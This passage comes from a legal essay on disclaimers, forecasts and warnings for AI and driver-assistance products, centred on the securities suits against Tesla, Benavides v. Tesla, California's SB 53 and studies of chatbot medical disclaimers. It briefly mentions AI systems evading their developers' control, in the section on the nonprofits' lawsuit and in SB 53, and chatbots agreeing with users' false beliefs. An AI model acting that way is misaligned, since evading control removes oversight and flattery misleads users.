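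Both could still rely on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, an older rule made by judges. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that private companies can use it. Under the doctrine, specific cautionary language can make a forecast immaterial, because a reasonable investor who read the whole document would not have relied on the forecast.

The standard example is the Taj Mahal, a casino that Donald Trump was building in Atlantic City. The prospectus told bond buyers that the partnership behind it believed the casino would earn enough to repay them. The next sentence cautioned that results might not meet expectations. The prospectus also warned that the casino had no operating history, that nobody had run one that size in the city, that competition was intense, and that a foreclosure before completion wouldn't raise enough to pay the bondholders back. The bondholders sued, but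 a federal appeals court ruled against them. The court added that warnings have to address the particular forecast, and that a general warning about risk would ordinarily not be enough.

The warning "AI technology involves risks and uncertainties" would fail that test for the April promise. A more specific warning, such as "The agent made serious errors in 38 of our last 100 test jobs, and we don't yet know how to prevent most of them", would probably pass.

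### Why disclaimers count for more with investors

Investors buy a share of a company's future, so they want forecasts. If every missed target could lead to a class action, many companies would stop publishing forecasts. Investors also benefit from analysts who study the risk factors and trade on them, because a caution can then affect the share price that even a careless investor pays. And an investor can spread money over fifty companies. The florist has only one tax return, and no analyst reads the terms of service for her.

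These reasons justify treating forecasts differently in documents written for the market. They are weaker for podcasts and social media, where small shareholders hear the boast alongside customers and may never see the document that qualifies it. The argument about share prices also doesn't apply to a start-up whose shares nobody trades. None of this justifies leniency about what a product can do now, because a company that is afraid to predict next year's error rate can still describe this year's accurately.

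### Tesla's investors and Tesla's drivers

Two Michigan pension funds led a suit over statements that Tesla and Musk made about self-driving technology between 2019 and 2023. Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin dismissed it in 2024. Hawkins (2024) reported in The Verge that she considered many of Musk's claims "corporate puffery" and others forward-looking. According to Insurance Journal (2024), she also rejected the argument that Musk's profit of nearly $34 billion from selling shares showed he was cashing out at other shareholders' expense. She let the investors rewrite their complaint, then dismissed the new version too.

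The Ninth Circuit upheld that result on 2 December 2025 in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*. The investors had objected to Musk's safety claims. The judges noted that Tesla described its technology as needing "a fully attentive driver", so they took Musk to mean that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it. They did not think "capable of zero intervention drives" suggested that the cars were already autonomous, partly because Musk had said he still had to intervene.

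The investors also challenged eight statements about timing. The court treated at least four of them as opinions under *Omnicare*, and found that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved the dates he gave. Tesla's repeated warnings that development might take longer than planned also made deliberate recklessness less likely. The decision isn't binding precedent, and the panel refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026).

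Two weeks after the Ninth Circuit ruled, the California DMV adopted the finding that Tesla's product names misled car buyers despite the company's disclaimers. Drivers have also done better than investors in court. The Deep Dive's *Federal Judge Approves Tesla Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims* reports that Judge Rita Lin let drivers pursue a class action over Tesla's claims from 2016 to 2024 that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving.

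Disclaimers explain only part of the difference. The investors had to prove fraud, and a 1995 statute required them to set out facts giving a "strong inference" of it before they could see any of Tesla's internal documents. The DMV didn't have to meet that standard. Still, the Ninth Circuit was generous about "zero intervention drives". A car that completes one trip without intervention is capable of such drives in the same sense that the bookkeeping agent is capable of a correct tax return, but most listeners want to know how often they succeed.

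A second investor suit against Tesla, under way in Texas, covers April 2023 to June 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Musk Sued by Shareholders Over Robotaxi Claims* (2025). Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al* reports that Tesla asked the judge to dismiss the suit in April 2026, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations". General Motors has also defeated investor claims, which concerned the self-driving cars of its subsidiary Cruise. Its lawyers announced in Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) that a Michigan federal judge had dismissed the remaining claims against it.

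### Delphia and Global Predictions

Regulators have found it easier to act against false claims about what a company's AI already does. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers for a total of $400,000 (SEC, 2024). Delphia had claimed that its AI learned from clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", but the SEC found that it didn't have the AI and machine learning capabilities it claimed. The SEC also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" on its website and on social media.

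Delphia's line contained a factual claim about how the company invested, mixed with what sounds like a boast and a forecast. No reasonable client would expect every prediction to come true, but the factual claim resembles the one about patented technology in *Omnicare*, where the speaker is responsible for the fact even if the opinion around it is sincere.

The SEC also objected to a "liability hedge clause" in Global Predictions' contract, a term meant to limit what an adviser owes its clients. So disclaimers don't always protect a company under investor law, and some can get it into trouble. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Fines Two Firms for Bogus Artificial Intelligence Claims* (2024) reports that Global Predictions said it had clarified how its marketing described its use of AI and was "pleased to put this behind us".

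### Whether an interview is advertising

The remaining defence is the First Amendment. Commercial speech, which at its core is speech that proposes a sale, has less protection than political or scientific speech, and misleading commercial speech has none. If an executive's remark counts as a contribution to public debate, a state can't punish an innocent mistake in it the way it could in an advertisement.

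In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court took a broad view of commercial speech. Activists had accused Nike of mistreating workers in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike defended itself in press releases and letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky sued under California's consumer statutes, alleging that these replies contained false statements. Nike answered that it was taking part in a debate about globalisation.

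The California Supreme Court sided with Kasky by four votes to three. It considered the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike was a business, it was addressing people who bought its shoes or influenced buyers, and it was making factual statements about its own operations to protect sales. The court didn't decide whether the statements were false. The dissenters objected that Nike could be held liable for honest mistakes while its critics could not, which is a serious problem in an argument about working conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. *Kasky* therefore remains California law, but federal courts tend to put more weight on whether a message looks like an advertisement, mentions a product and has an economic motive.

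The podcast interview would probably be commercial speech under *Kasky*, because the chief executive runs the company, many listeners own businesses, and "99 returns in 100" is a factual claim about the company's product. A social media post linking to the sign-up page would be easier to classify as commercial speech, even under the federal approach. If the executive instead told a Senate committee that AI will replace most accountants by 2035, a consumer suit over that testimony should fail, because the executive would be speaking to legislators about a whole profession.

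An essay on an executive's personal website about the future of work is harder to classify, particularly if one paragraph praises the company's AI agent. Courts could sensibly treat only that paragraph as commercial speech. Otherwise a company could protect any sales claim by placing it in an essay about broader issues.

Investors don't have to show that a remark was advertising. Musk's posts about taking Tesla private went to a jury, which found that they weren't materially false, according to Mealey's *Panel Upholds Denial Of Tesla Investor's Motion For New Trial* (2024).

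### When executives warn of disaster

Some AI executives warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe while their companies sell it for everyday use. On 12 November 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits accuse the companies of knowingly creating technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the nonprofits want a San Francisco judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

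Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on executives' own statements. In 2015 Sam Altman predicted that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The complaint also cites Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

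The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta use executives' warnings as evidence that the companies know their products are dangerous. They don't accuse the executives of exaggerating, and write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post, lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. They include developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, but not making misleading statements.

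Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The companies will probably argue that the warnings were opinions about AI in general, and that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry. OpenAI can add that Altman made the 2015 remark before the company existed. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers an antitrust suit with the opposite complaint, which accuses some of the same companies of coordinating to slow AI development.

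Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, is closer to ordinary deception law. The state accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, alleging that the chatbot gave information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm. In September the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without outside supervision. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it would work with Florida on industry-wide policies.

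Altman's public warnings about AI would be little help to OpenAI in such a case. A parent who hears that AI might end the world learns nothing about how a chatbot talks to a depressed teenager. The warning may even work as a boast, because a technology that could destroy civilisation sounds more than capable of everyday tasks such as helping with homework. Nobody can tell from the words alone how strong that effect is, but a copy test could measure it by showing one group the product's advertising with the warning and another group the advertising alone.

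If every warning is used as evidence in a lawsuit, executives have a reason to stop giving them, and the public may lose some of its best-informed sources on the danger. Investor law would still require companies that sell shares to the public to disclose serious risks, but a registration statement is a poor replacement for an executive speaking plainly, because far fewer people will read it.

### California's SB 53

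California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

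The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is more forgiving than the FTC's test, under which good faith is no defence. Suppose an executive tells a reporter that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, although the company's researchers have found that it can. Even if the executive believed the statement, making it without asking the researchers would hardly be reasonable. A boast such as "Our most responsible model yet" is probably too vague to violate the ban.

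Amodei's 25% estimate is probably outside it too, because he was talking about the future of AI in general and seems to have been sincere. But the wording covers exaggerated danger as well as exaggerated safety. A developer that told investors, without any basis, that its unreleased model could shut down a power grid would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk.

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, and only from developers above the revenue threshold. The maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The ban also doesn't cover smaller harms. If a developer falsely tells parents that its chatbot is safe for a teenager, or the florist that she can dismiss her accountant, the parents and the florist have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

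## Warnings about danger, and promotion that undermines them

Consumer law mainly protects buyers, and Naibel Benavides had not bought anything from Tesla. Her family and Dillon Angulo sued under product liability law instead, and one of their claims was failure to warn. Advertising matters to that claim because it can persuade users to ignore a warning or believe there is no danger.

### What an injured person has to prove

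A failure-to-warn claim has four elements: the company had a duty to warn, its warning was inadequate, the inadequacy caused an accident, and the accident injured someone. The florist lost only money, so suppose the bookkeeping company also sells an agent that runs a bakery's gas ovens, and the agent sometimes relights a burner that someone has turned off. A baker turns off an oven, reaches in to clean it and burns his arm.

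The company had a duty to warn the baker because it knew about the relighting and he had no reason to expect it. The line in its manual, "Supervise the agent at all times", was inadequate because it didn't mention relighting or burns. He would have closed the gas valve first if he had known, so the missing warning caused his injury. Some states make causation easier to prove by presuming that a user would have followed an adequate warning unless the company proves otherwise.

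The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the main ruling in *Benavides v. Tesla* by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out Florida's version of these rules. A warning must make the possible harm apparent and be forceful enough that a reasonable person would take care in proportion to the danger. The injured person doesn't have to be the user. In a 1991 Florida case, a woman sued a paint manufacturer for not warning the painters at her workplace that mixing its paint could give bystanders breathing problems.

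Companies have two important defences. First, they don't have to warn about a danger that is obvious to a reasonable person or that this particular user already knew about, because the user would learn nothing new from the warning. In *Anthony Leslie v. Daimler Trucks North America LLC* (2025), a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, a driver had hit stopped traffic at about 70 miles per hour. The crash broke open his truck's fuel tank, and the fire burned more than 90% of his body. He sued the manufacturer for failing to warn him, but Casemine's *No Duty to Warn of "Open-and-Obvious" Fuel-Fire Risks* reports that he lost under Georgia's version of the rule.

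A lot depends on how the court describes the danger. Most drivers know that a high-speed crash can start a fire, but few would know whether one truck's tank breaks more easily than another's.

The other defence is that a person who never read a warning usually can't complain about its wording. Better wording on a label that nobody looked at would have changed nothing, so the bad wording didn't cause the injury. The paint case is one authority for this rule. The rule is logical but awkward in practice, because it helps the companies whose warnings people are least likely to read. Florida courts therefore make an exception when the company is to blame for the user's failure to read. In one case, a manufacturer designed a vehicle for two riders but put the warning where only the driver could easily see it.

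### Overpromotion

A company can also cancel the effect of an adequate printed warning by promoting the product too strongly, which lawyers call overpromotion. The leading case is *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (California Supreme Court, 1973). Parke-Davis made Chloromycetin, an antibiotic that in rare cases stopped patients' bone marrow from producing blood cells. The company disclosed this risk in its printed warnings and told doctors not to use the drug for minor infections. Phyllis Stevens died of the blood disorder after her doctor prescribed the drug.

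Makers of prescription drugs generally have to warn the doctor rather than the patient, so the case depended on what had influenced the doctor. Parke-Davis had promoted Chloromycetin heavily through sales representatives and through advertisements in medical journals, some of which did not mention the danger. The court held that a jury could find that this campaign had weakened the printed warnings.

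The doctor knew about the risk, and Parke-Davis argued that his decision to prescribe the drug anyway was the real cause of the death. The court replied that the company could have foreseen that decision, because heavy promotion might persuade doctors, consciously or not, to prescribe the drug to patients who didn't need it. A company can therefore still be liable when the doctor knew what its warning said.

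This rule favors plaintiffs, because a company can hardly disprove unconscious influence. Later courts have limited it. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), a widow argued that Pfizer should have warned doctors that its antidepressant Zoloft could lead to suicide. Her husband's doctor testified that he had not read the label or relied on Pfizer's sales representatives, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for the company. A plaintiff therefore needs some evidence that the promotion reached the person who made the decision.

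Suppose the oven company had printed a perfect warning about relighting but also run an advertisement in which a baker naps while the agent does the baking. A baker who had seen the advertisement could draw support from *Stevens*, but *Motus* would hurt one who hadn't. Courts have mostly applied the doctrine to medicines, but the reasoning seems at least as strong for consumer products, since a baker has less training than a doctor in judging a sales pitch.

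### What George McGee believed

In 2019, Autopilot combined cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead with a feature that steered within the lane. On Card Sound Road the cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour, but George McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. The display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but the car neither braked nor alerted him to any of them.

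McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He testified that he had known the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. He agreed that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. But he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and "avoid crashes", and that he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

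### Whether the danger was obvious

Tesla asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that it had no duty to warn because every driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Judge Beth Bloom instead defined the relevant danger as relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she found that reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious.

The judge's first reason was the name "Autopilot." Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, had testified that it could make drivers overconfident, and the judge agreed that it arguably implied more ability than the car had. A California judge later found the name misleading in the state's licensing case.

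The judge's other main reason was what Elon Musk had told the public before the crash. He had claimed that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, and that about half a million people would have been saved if everyone had it. He had also predicted that Tesla would need to check for hands on the wheel for "at least six months or something like that". Tesla's website carried a safety report that seemed to show cars using Autopilot were far safer than others. She therefore found a genuine dispute about whether an average consumer would know not to trust the system.

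There was no evidence that McGee had heard any of Musk's statements, and he didn't think they had affected his decision to buy the car. The judge considered this irrelevant to whether the danger was obvious, because that test concerns a reasonable person, not the individual driver. She used the name, the interviews and the website together as evidence of what the public had been led to believe. The FTC assesses an advertisement's overall impression in much the same way, but the judge was deciding whether Tesla had to warn anyone at all.

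The evidence of what the public believed was thin. The judge cited Tesla's own surveys, including one in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers (about 7%) thought the car could drive itself. That share would probably be too low to prove deception in a false advertising case. Cummings conceded that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, had concluded that the name was misleading. The plaintiffs also only needed to show that people expected the car to brake for a parked car. That mistake is milder than believing the car drove itself and probably more common, and the German figure doesn't measure it.

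Tesla also argued that McGee personally knew the danger, since he had accepted responsibility for the car. The judge replied that knowing you are responsible for a car is different from knowing that it may not brake. She suggested that a juror might see McGee as a ship's captain who was responsible for the voyage but believed his first mate could take over safely. The distinction matters for any AI product whose terms make users responsible for checking its work, because a user can accept that responsibility without learning how often the product fails.

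### The screen and the manual

Tesla did warn McGee in some sense, so the judge had to decide whether its warnings were adequate. Before McGee could use the steering feature for the first time, he had to accept a message on the touchscreen that told him to turn it on only if he would pay close attention and be ready to take over. Every time he used it, the car displayed a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel.

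The judge found these messages "more akin to instructions than warnings" because they left out what could happen to a driver who ignored them. Florida law requires some wording about the danger, such as the risk of serious injury or death. Tesla later objected that this amounted to demanding "an additional warning to follow its warnings", when everyone knows that careless driving can kill. That objection is reasonable for a line such as "inattention can cause death", but less convincing for "this car may not brake for a parked vehicle", because McGee apparently didn't know that.

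The owner's manual came much closer to this. It warned that the cruise control could not detect everything, that above 50 miles per hour it might fail to brake for a stationary vehicle in some situations, and that relying on it to avoid a collision could lead to serious injury or death. It told drivers not to use the steering feature where pedestrians might be present. The judge thought these warnings appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous", but left open whether they were legally adequate.

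McGee had never opened the manual, which would normally have ended this part of the claim. But under Florida law a warning can be defective because of where a company puts it, even if the wording is good. Tesla provided the manual on the car's touchscreen. Cummings testified that it was hard to get to, and that Tesla had no way to ensure that drivers saw the warnings. The judge concluded that a jury should decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee's failure to read them.

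This is probably the weakest step in her reasoning. According to Tesla, McGee had never read the paper manuals for his other cars either, so a printed copy in the glovebox would probably have made no difference. The argument about placement is much stronger for the touchscreen message, which he could not avoid. Tesla used that message to give an instruction and left the dangers in the manual.

### Why the misrepresentation claim failed

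The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that harms someone who relies on it. The judge dismissed this claim because Benavides and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla told the public.

Their lawyers cited a U.S. Supreme Court case about mail fraud to argue that McGee's reliance on Tesla's statements was enough. The judge replied that Florida requires the injured person to have relied on the statement, and that liability for fraud extends further than liability for carelessness. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, emphasised a related reason, that Tesla owed the two of them no direct duty over what it told its customers.

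This claim rarely helps bystanders injured by an AI product, because people who never use a product have rarely relied on its advertising. Buyers can have trouble with it too. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla asked the Ninth Circuit to break up the class action Judge Rita Lin had allowed over its self-driving claims, arguing that nothing showed that every buyer had seen the statement on its website. The court has since broken up the class, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*, so the drivers are no longer as far ahead of Tesla's investors as they were.

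Musk's statements therefore couldn't support a claim that Tesla had misled the two victims, but they could still help show that Tesla should have warned its drivers better.

### The verdict

Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million before the trial and that Tesla refused. The judge let the jury hear Musk's statements about Autopilot in general, because the statements could help jurors decide what an ordinary consumer would have expected from the car. She excluded statements that were clearly about the future or only about fully self-driving cars.

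The jury returned its verdict on 1 August 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). It put the victims' losses at about $129 million and found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with both families, so the verdict required payment only from Tesla:

Compensatory damages = 33% × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

Of this, $19.5 million was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Stempel of Reuters reported that this was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

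The verdict doesn't establish that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The plaintiffs gave the jury several theories about the car's design as well as the claim about warnings, and Tesla pointed out that nobody can tell which the jury accepted.

### Tesla's case against the verdict

On 29 August 2025, Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It repeated that it had no duty to warn drivers about an obvious danger, and argued that it had warned McGee extensively anyway. Besides the manual and the messages, the car gave him one audible alert and four visual ones in the 75 seconds before the crash.

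Tesla's best argument was that the plaintiffs had no proof another warning would have changed what McGee did. He hadn't read the manual, had ignored the alerts, and had carried on using Autopilot after all 23 shut-offs. He said in his deposition that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read the manual. The plaintiffs' lawyers used this to argue that the manual was inadequate, but it also suggests that reading it would not have saved anyone.

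The plaintiffs can answer that the alerts concerned McGee's hands and eyes, while his mistaken belief was about the brakes. A driver who thinks the car will stop by itself may treat a reminder to hold the wheel as a formality. That is plausible, but no one tested it on drivers, and the plaintiffs' experts admitted that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

Tesla also objected to the use of Musk's statements. It argued that they were mostly about future cars, that McGee hadn't heard them, and that Musk had warned that Autopilot did not respond to traffic lights or stop signs. By Tesla's account, the judge ruled at the end of the trial that the statements hadn't caused the crash, so the jury could not use them to decide on punitive damages. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers still built their closing argument around them.

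Tesla went too far, though, in arguing that Musk never promised anything like the braking that the plaintiffs said consumers expected. In September 2016 he told the public that the car's radar would detect anything large or metallic and start to brake, and that this probably worked better with Autopilot on. He said it didn't matter whether the object was a pile-up, a truck or "an alien spaceship", because the car would detect something dense ahead and "it should not hit that". He was describing Tesla's current technology, not making a forecast. Tesla could fairly reply that he said this more than two years before the crash, and that the manual said something quite different.

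Finally, Tesla argued that the verdict would make roads more dangerous. Any safety feature may encourage a few reckless drivers while protecting many careful ones, and if manufacturers have to pay for the reckless ones, they may leave the feature out. This is a serious argument against making companies pay for every misuse of a helpful product. It is a much weaker defense of exaggerating what the product can do, since Tesla could have sold the same feature under a more modest name.

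Judge Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the court that had ruled for the truck manufacturer in *Leslie*. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which they say is the limit under Florida law. That would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

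Business groups supported Tesla on the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that it makes no sense to hold manufacturers liable for not warning about obvious risks, and it calls the likely effect of large verdicts an "innovation tax". Washington Legal Foundation emphasises in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury put most of the blame on the driver.

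Tesla probably has its best chance on the punitive damages. Florida allows them against a carmaker only for a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court ruled them out in *Tesla v. Banner*, a suit over another fatal Autopilot crash from 2019. Capriel (2025) reported in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* that the driver's widow had failed to show that Tesla probably knew the feature would cause death or serious injury. The court also credited Tesla for repeatedly warning drivers against misuse.

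Judge Bloom distinguished *Banner* because the plaintiffs in her case had more evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. The National Transportation Safety Board had recommended in 2017 that carmakers prevent drivers from using driver-assistance systems on unsuitable roads, but Tesla hadn't done so. Tesla replied that the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same, and that a federal court has to follow Florida's courts on Florida law.

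If the appeals court rejects only the punitive damages, the finding of liability will stand, and Tesla will still owe about $43 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. In September Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

### The trials Tesla won

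Two California juries sided with Tesla in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu. Her Model S had swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot, and the airbag had injured her face. Tesla argued that she had used Autopilot on a city street, against the instructions in the manual. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself.

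In October, a jury in Riverside County ruled for Tesla in a lawsuit over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 had left a highway and hit a tree, badly injuring his two passengers. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could be sure Autopilot was on. The vote was nine to three, though Marquette Law School writes that the jury had "no trouble" clearing Tesla.

These verdicts conflict with *Benavides* less than they first appear to. The Riverside jury found no manufacturing defect, meaning that nothing had gone wrong in building that particular car. Judge Bloom had dismissed the same kind of claim before the Florida trial because Tesla had built McGee's car as intended. The Florida jury considered whether the design itself was unsafe and whether Tesla had warned drivers properly.

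The victims differed too. Hsu had chosen to use Autopilot where the manual told her not to, so jurors could reasonably expect her to accept the consequences. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who never had a chance to read a warning. Three juries are too few to show a pattern, but sympathy for bystanders may well affect verdicts as much as the wording of a manual does.

### When a warning is not enough

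Even a perfect warning might not have protected Tesla from the claims about Autopilot's design. Under the current Restatement, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so and can't rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. The usual example is *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in 1998. Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim. A label on the tyre plainly warned never to do this and showed an exploding tyre throwing a worker into the air. The tyre exploded and badly injured him.

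The court upheld his compensation because the jury had evidence that other manufacturers already used a stronger design that would have prevented the explosion. A safer design protects people even when they forget a warning, misread it or get distracted. The rule requires a safer design only if its cost is reasonable and it doesn't make the product much less useful.

In *Benavides*, the proposed safer design was software that would keep Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads. The plaintiffs' experts testified that Cadillac's rival system, Super Cruise, had such a limit by 2019. Tesla's car let McGee turn on Autopilot even though the manual limited the types of road it should be used on.

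Tesla answered that industry guidance left the choice of road to the driver, and that no car sold in 2019 had all the features the experts wanted. It also argued that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from speeding or reaching for his phone. That last argument is a real difficulty for the plaintiffs, who replied that a driver who has to steer is less likely to take his eyes off the road. The judge thought a jury could accept their reply.

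Advertising can also weaken a company's defense of a product's design. Florida also treats a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and a company's advertising helps form that expectation. If the oven company's ads show a baker napping, customers will expect ovens that are safe to leave alone. A lockout that kept the gas off until someone pressed a button would bring the ovens closer to that expectation and protect bakers who never opened the manual.

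## Chatbot notices that answers may be wrong

Tesla put its most specific warnings in a manual that George McGee never opened. Chatbot developers can reach people more easily by putting a notice on the screen where users type. In 2025 the line under ChatGPT's text box read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Google and Anthropic used nearly the same words for Gemini and Claude.

The first sentence of ChatGPT's notice is a disclaimer and the second is an instruction. Neither is a warning, because neither describes the harm a mistake could do. Judge Bloom had the same objection to the messages on McGee's touchscreen. The notice also leaves out how often the chatbot is wrong and on which subjects. Users have to decide which information is important, and someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together may not realise how risky a wrong answer would be.

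In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, law professor Robin Feldman calls this kind of notice a "blanket warning" and expects courts to ask whether chatbots' warnings are sufficient.

### What people can learn from a constant notice

Suppose the florist asks a chatbot 100 tax questions and gets five wrong answers, all in the same confident tone as the rest. If the same notice appears under all 100, it can't help her find the five. Now suppose the developer shows the notice only when the chatbot seems likely to be wrong, and it appears under four of the wrong answers and ten of the right ones:

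Chance of an error with the notice = 4 ÷ (4 + 10) ≈ 29%

Chance of an error without it = 1 ÷ (1 + 85) ≈ 1%

She would now know which 14 answers to take to an accountant. The constant notice is useful to someone who thought computers never made mistakes, but it adds almost nothing after the first day.

A fixed warning can still be useful. The label on the tyre that injured Roberto Martinez never changed, and it showed exactly what could happen. A chatbot's fixed notice could be just as specific, such as "In long conversations, this chatbot may agree with beliefs that are false." Developers can reply that a tyre has only a few dangers, while people ask chatbots about everything, so a line for each danger would fill the screen. That is a good reason to put the warning in the answer, where it can depend on the question.

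### Disclaimers in medical answers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models include a disclaimer in answers about health. They asked each model 500 common medical questions, three times each, and counted statements that the model was not a doctor or could not give medical advice.

| Year of model's release | Models tested | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Highest share for one model |
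|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | 26.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | 16.5% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The averages make the decline look more consistent than it is. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, which attached disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of those on drug safety. One Gemini model accounts for most of the 2024 average. For questions about medical images, the researchers report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

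The researchers also didn't count advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They gave four models 227 real queries from patients with undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the 908 answers advised consulting a professional. Grok 3, which was in both studies, never included a disclaimer in the first, but 89% of its answers in the second told the patient to see a professional, sometimes urgently.

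For a patient, a referral such as "go to the emergency department now" is usually more useful than a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor", because the referral depends on the symptoms. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent cases. However, Reis and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the answers, and for some models its grades agreed only moderately with those of human doctors.

Newer models don't show a steady decline in disclaimers either. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every text answer but in none of their answers about images. Sharma and colleagues had generally found more disclaimers with images than with text. The rate seems to depend heavily on the model, the question and what the researchers count as a disclaimer.

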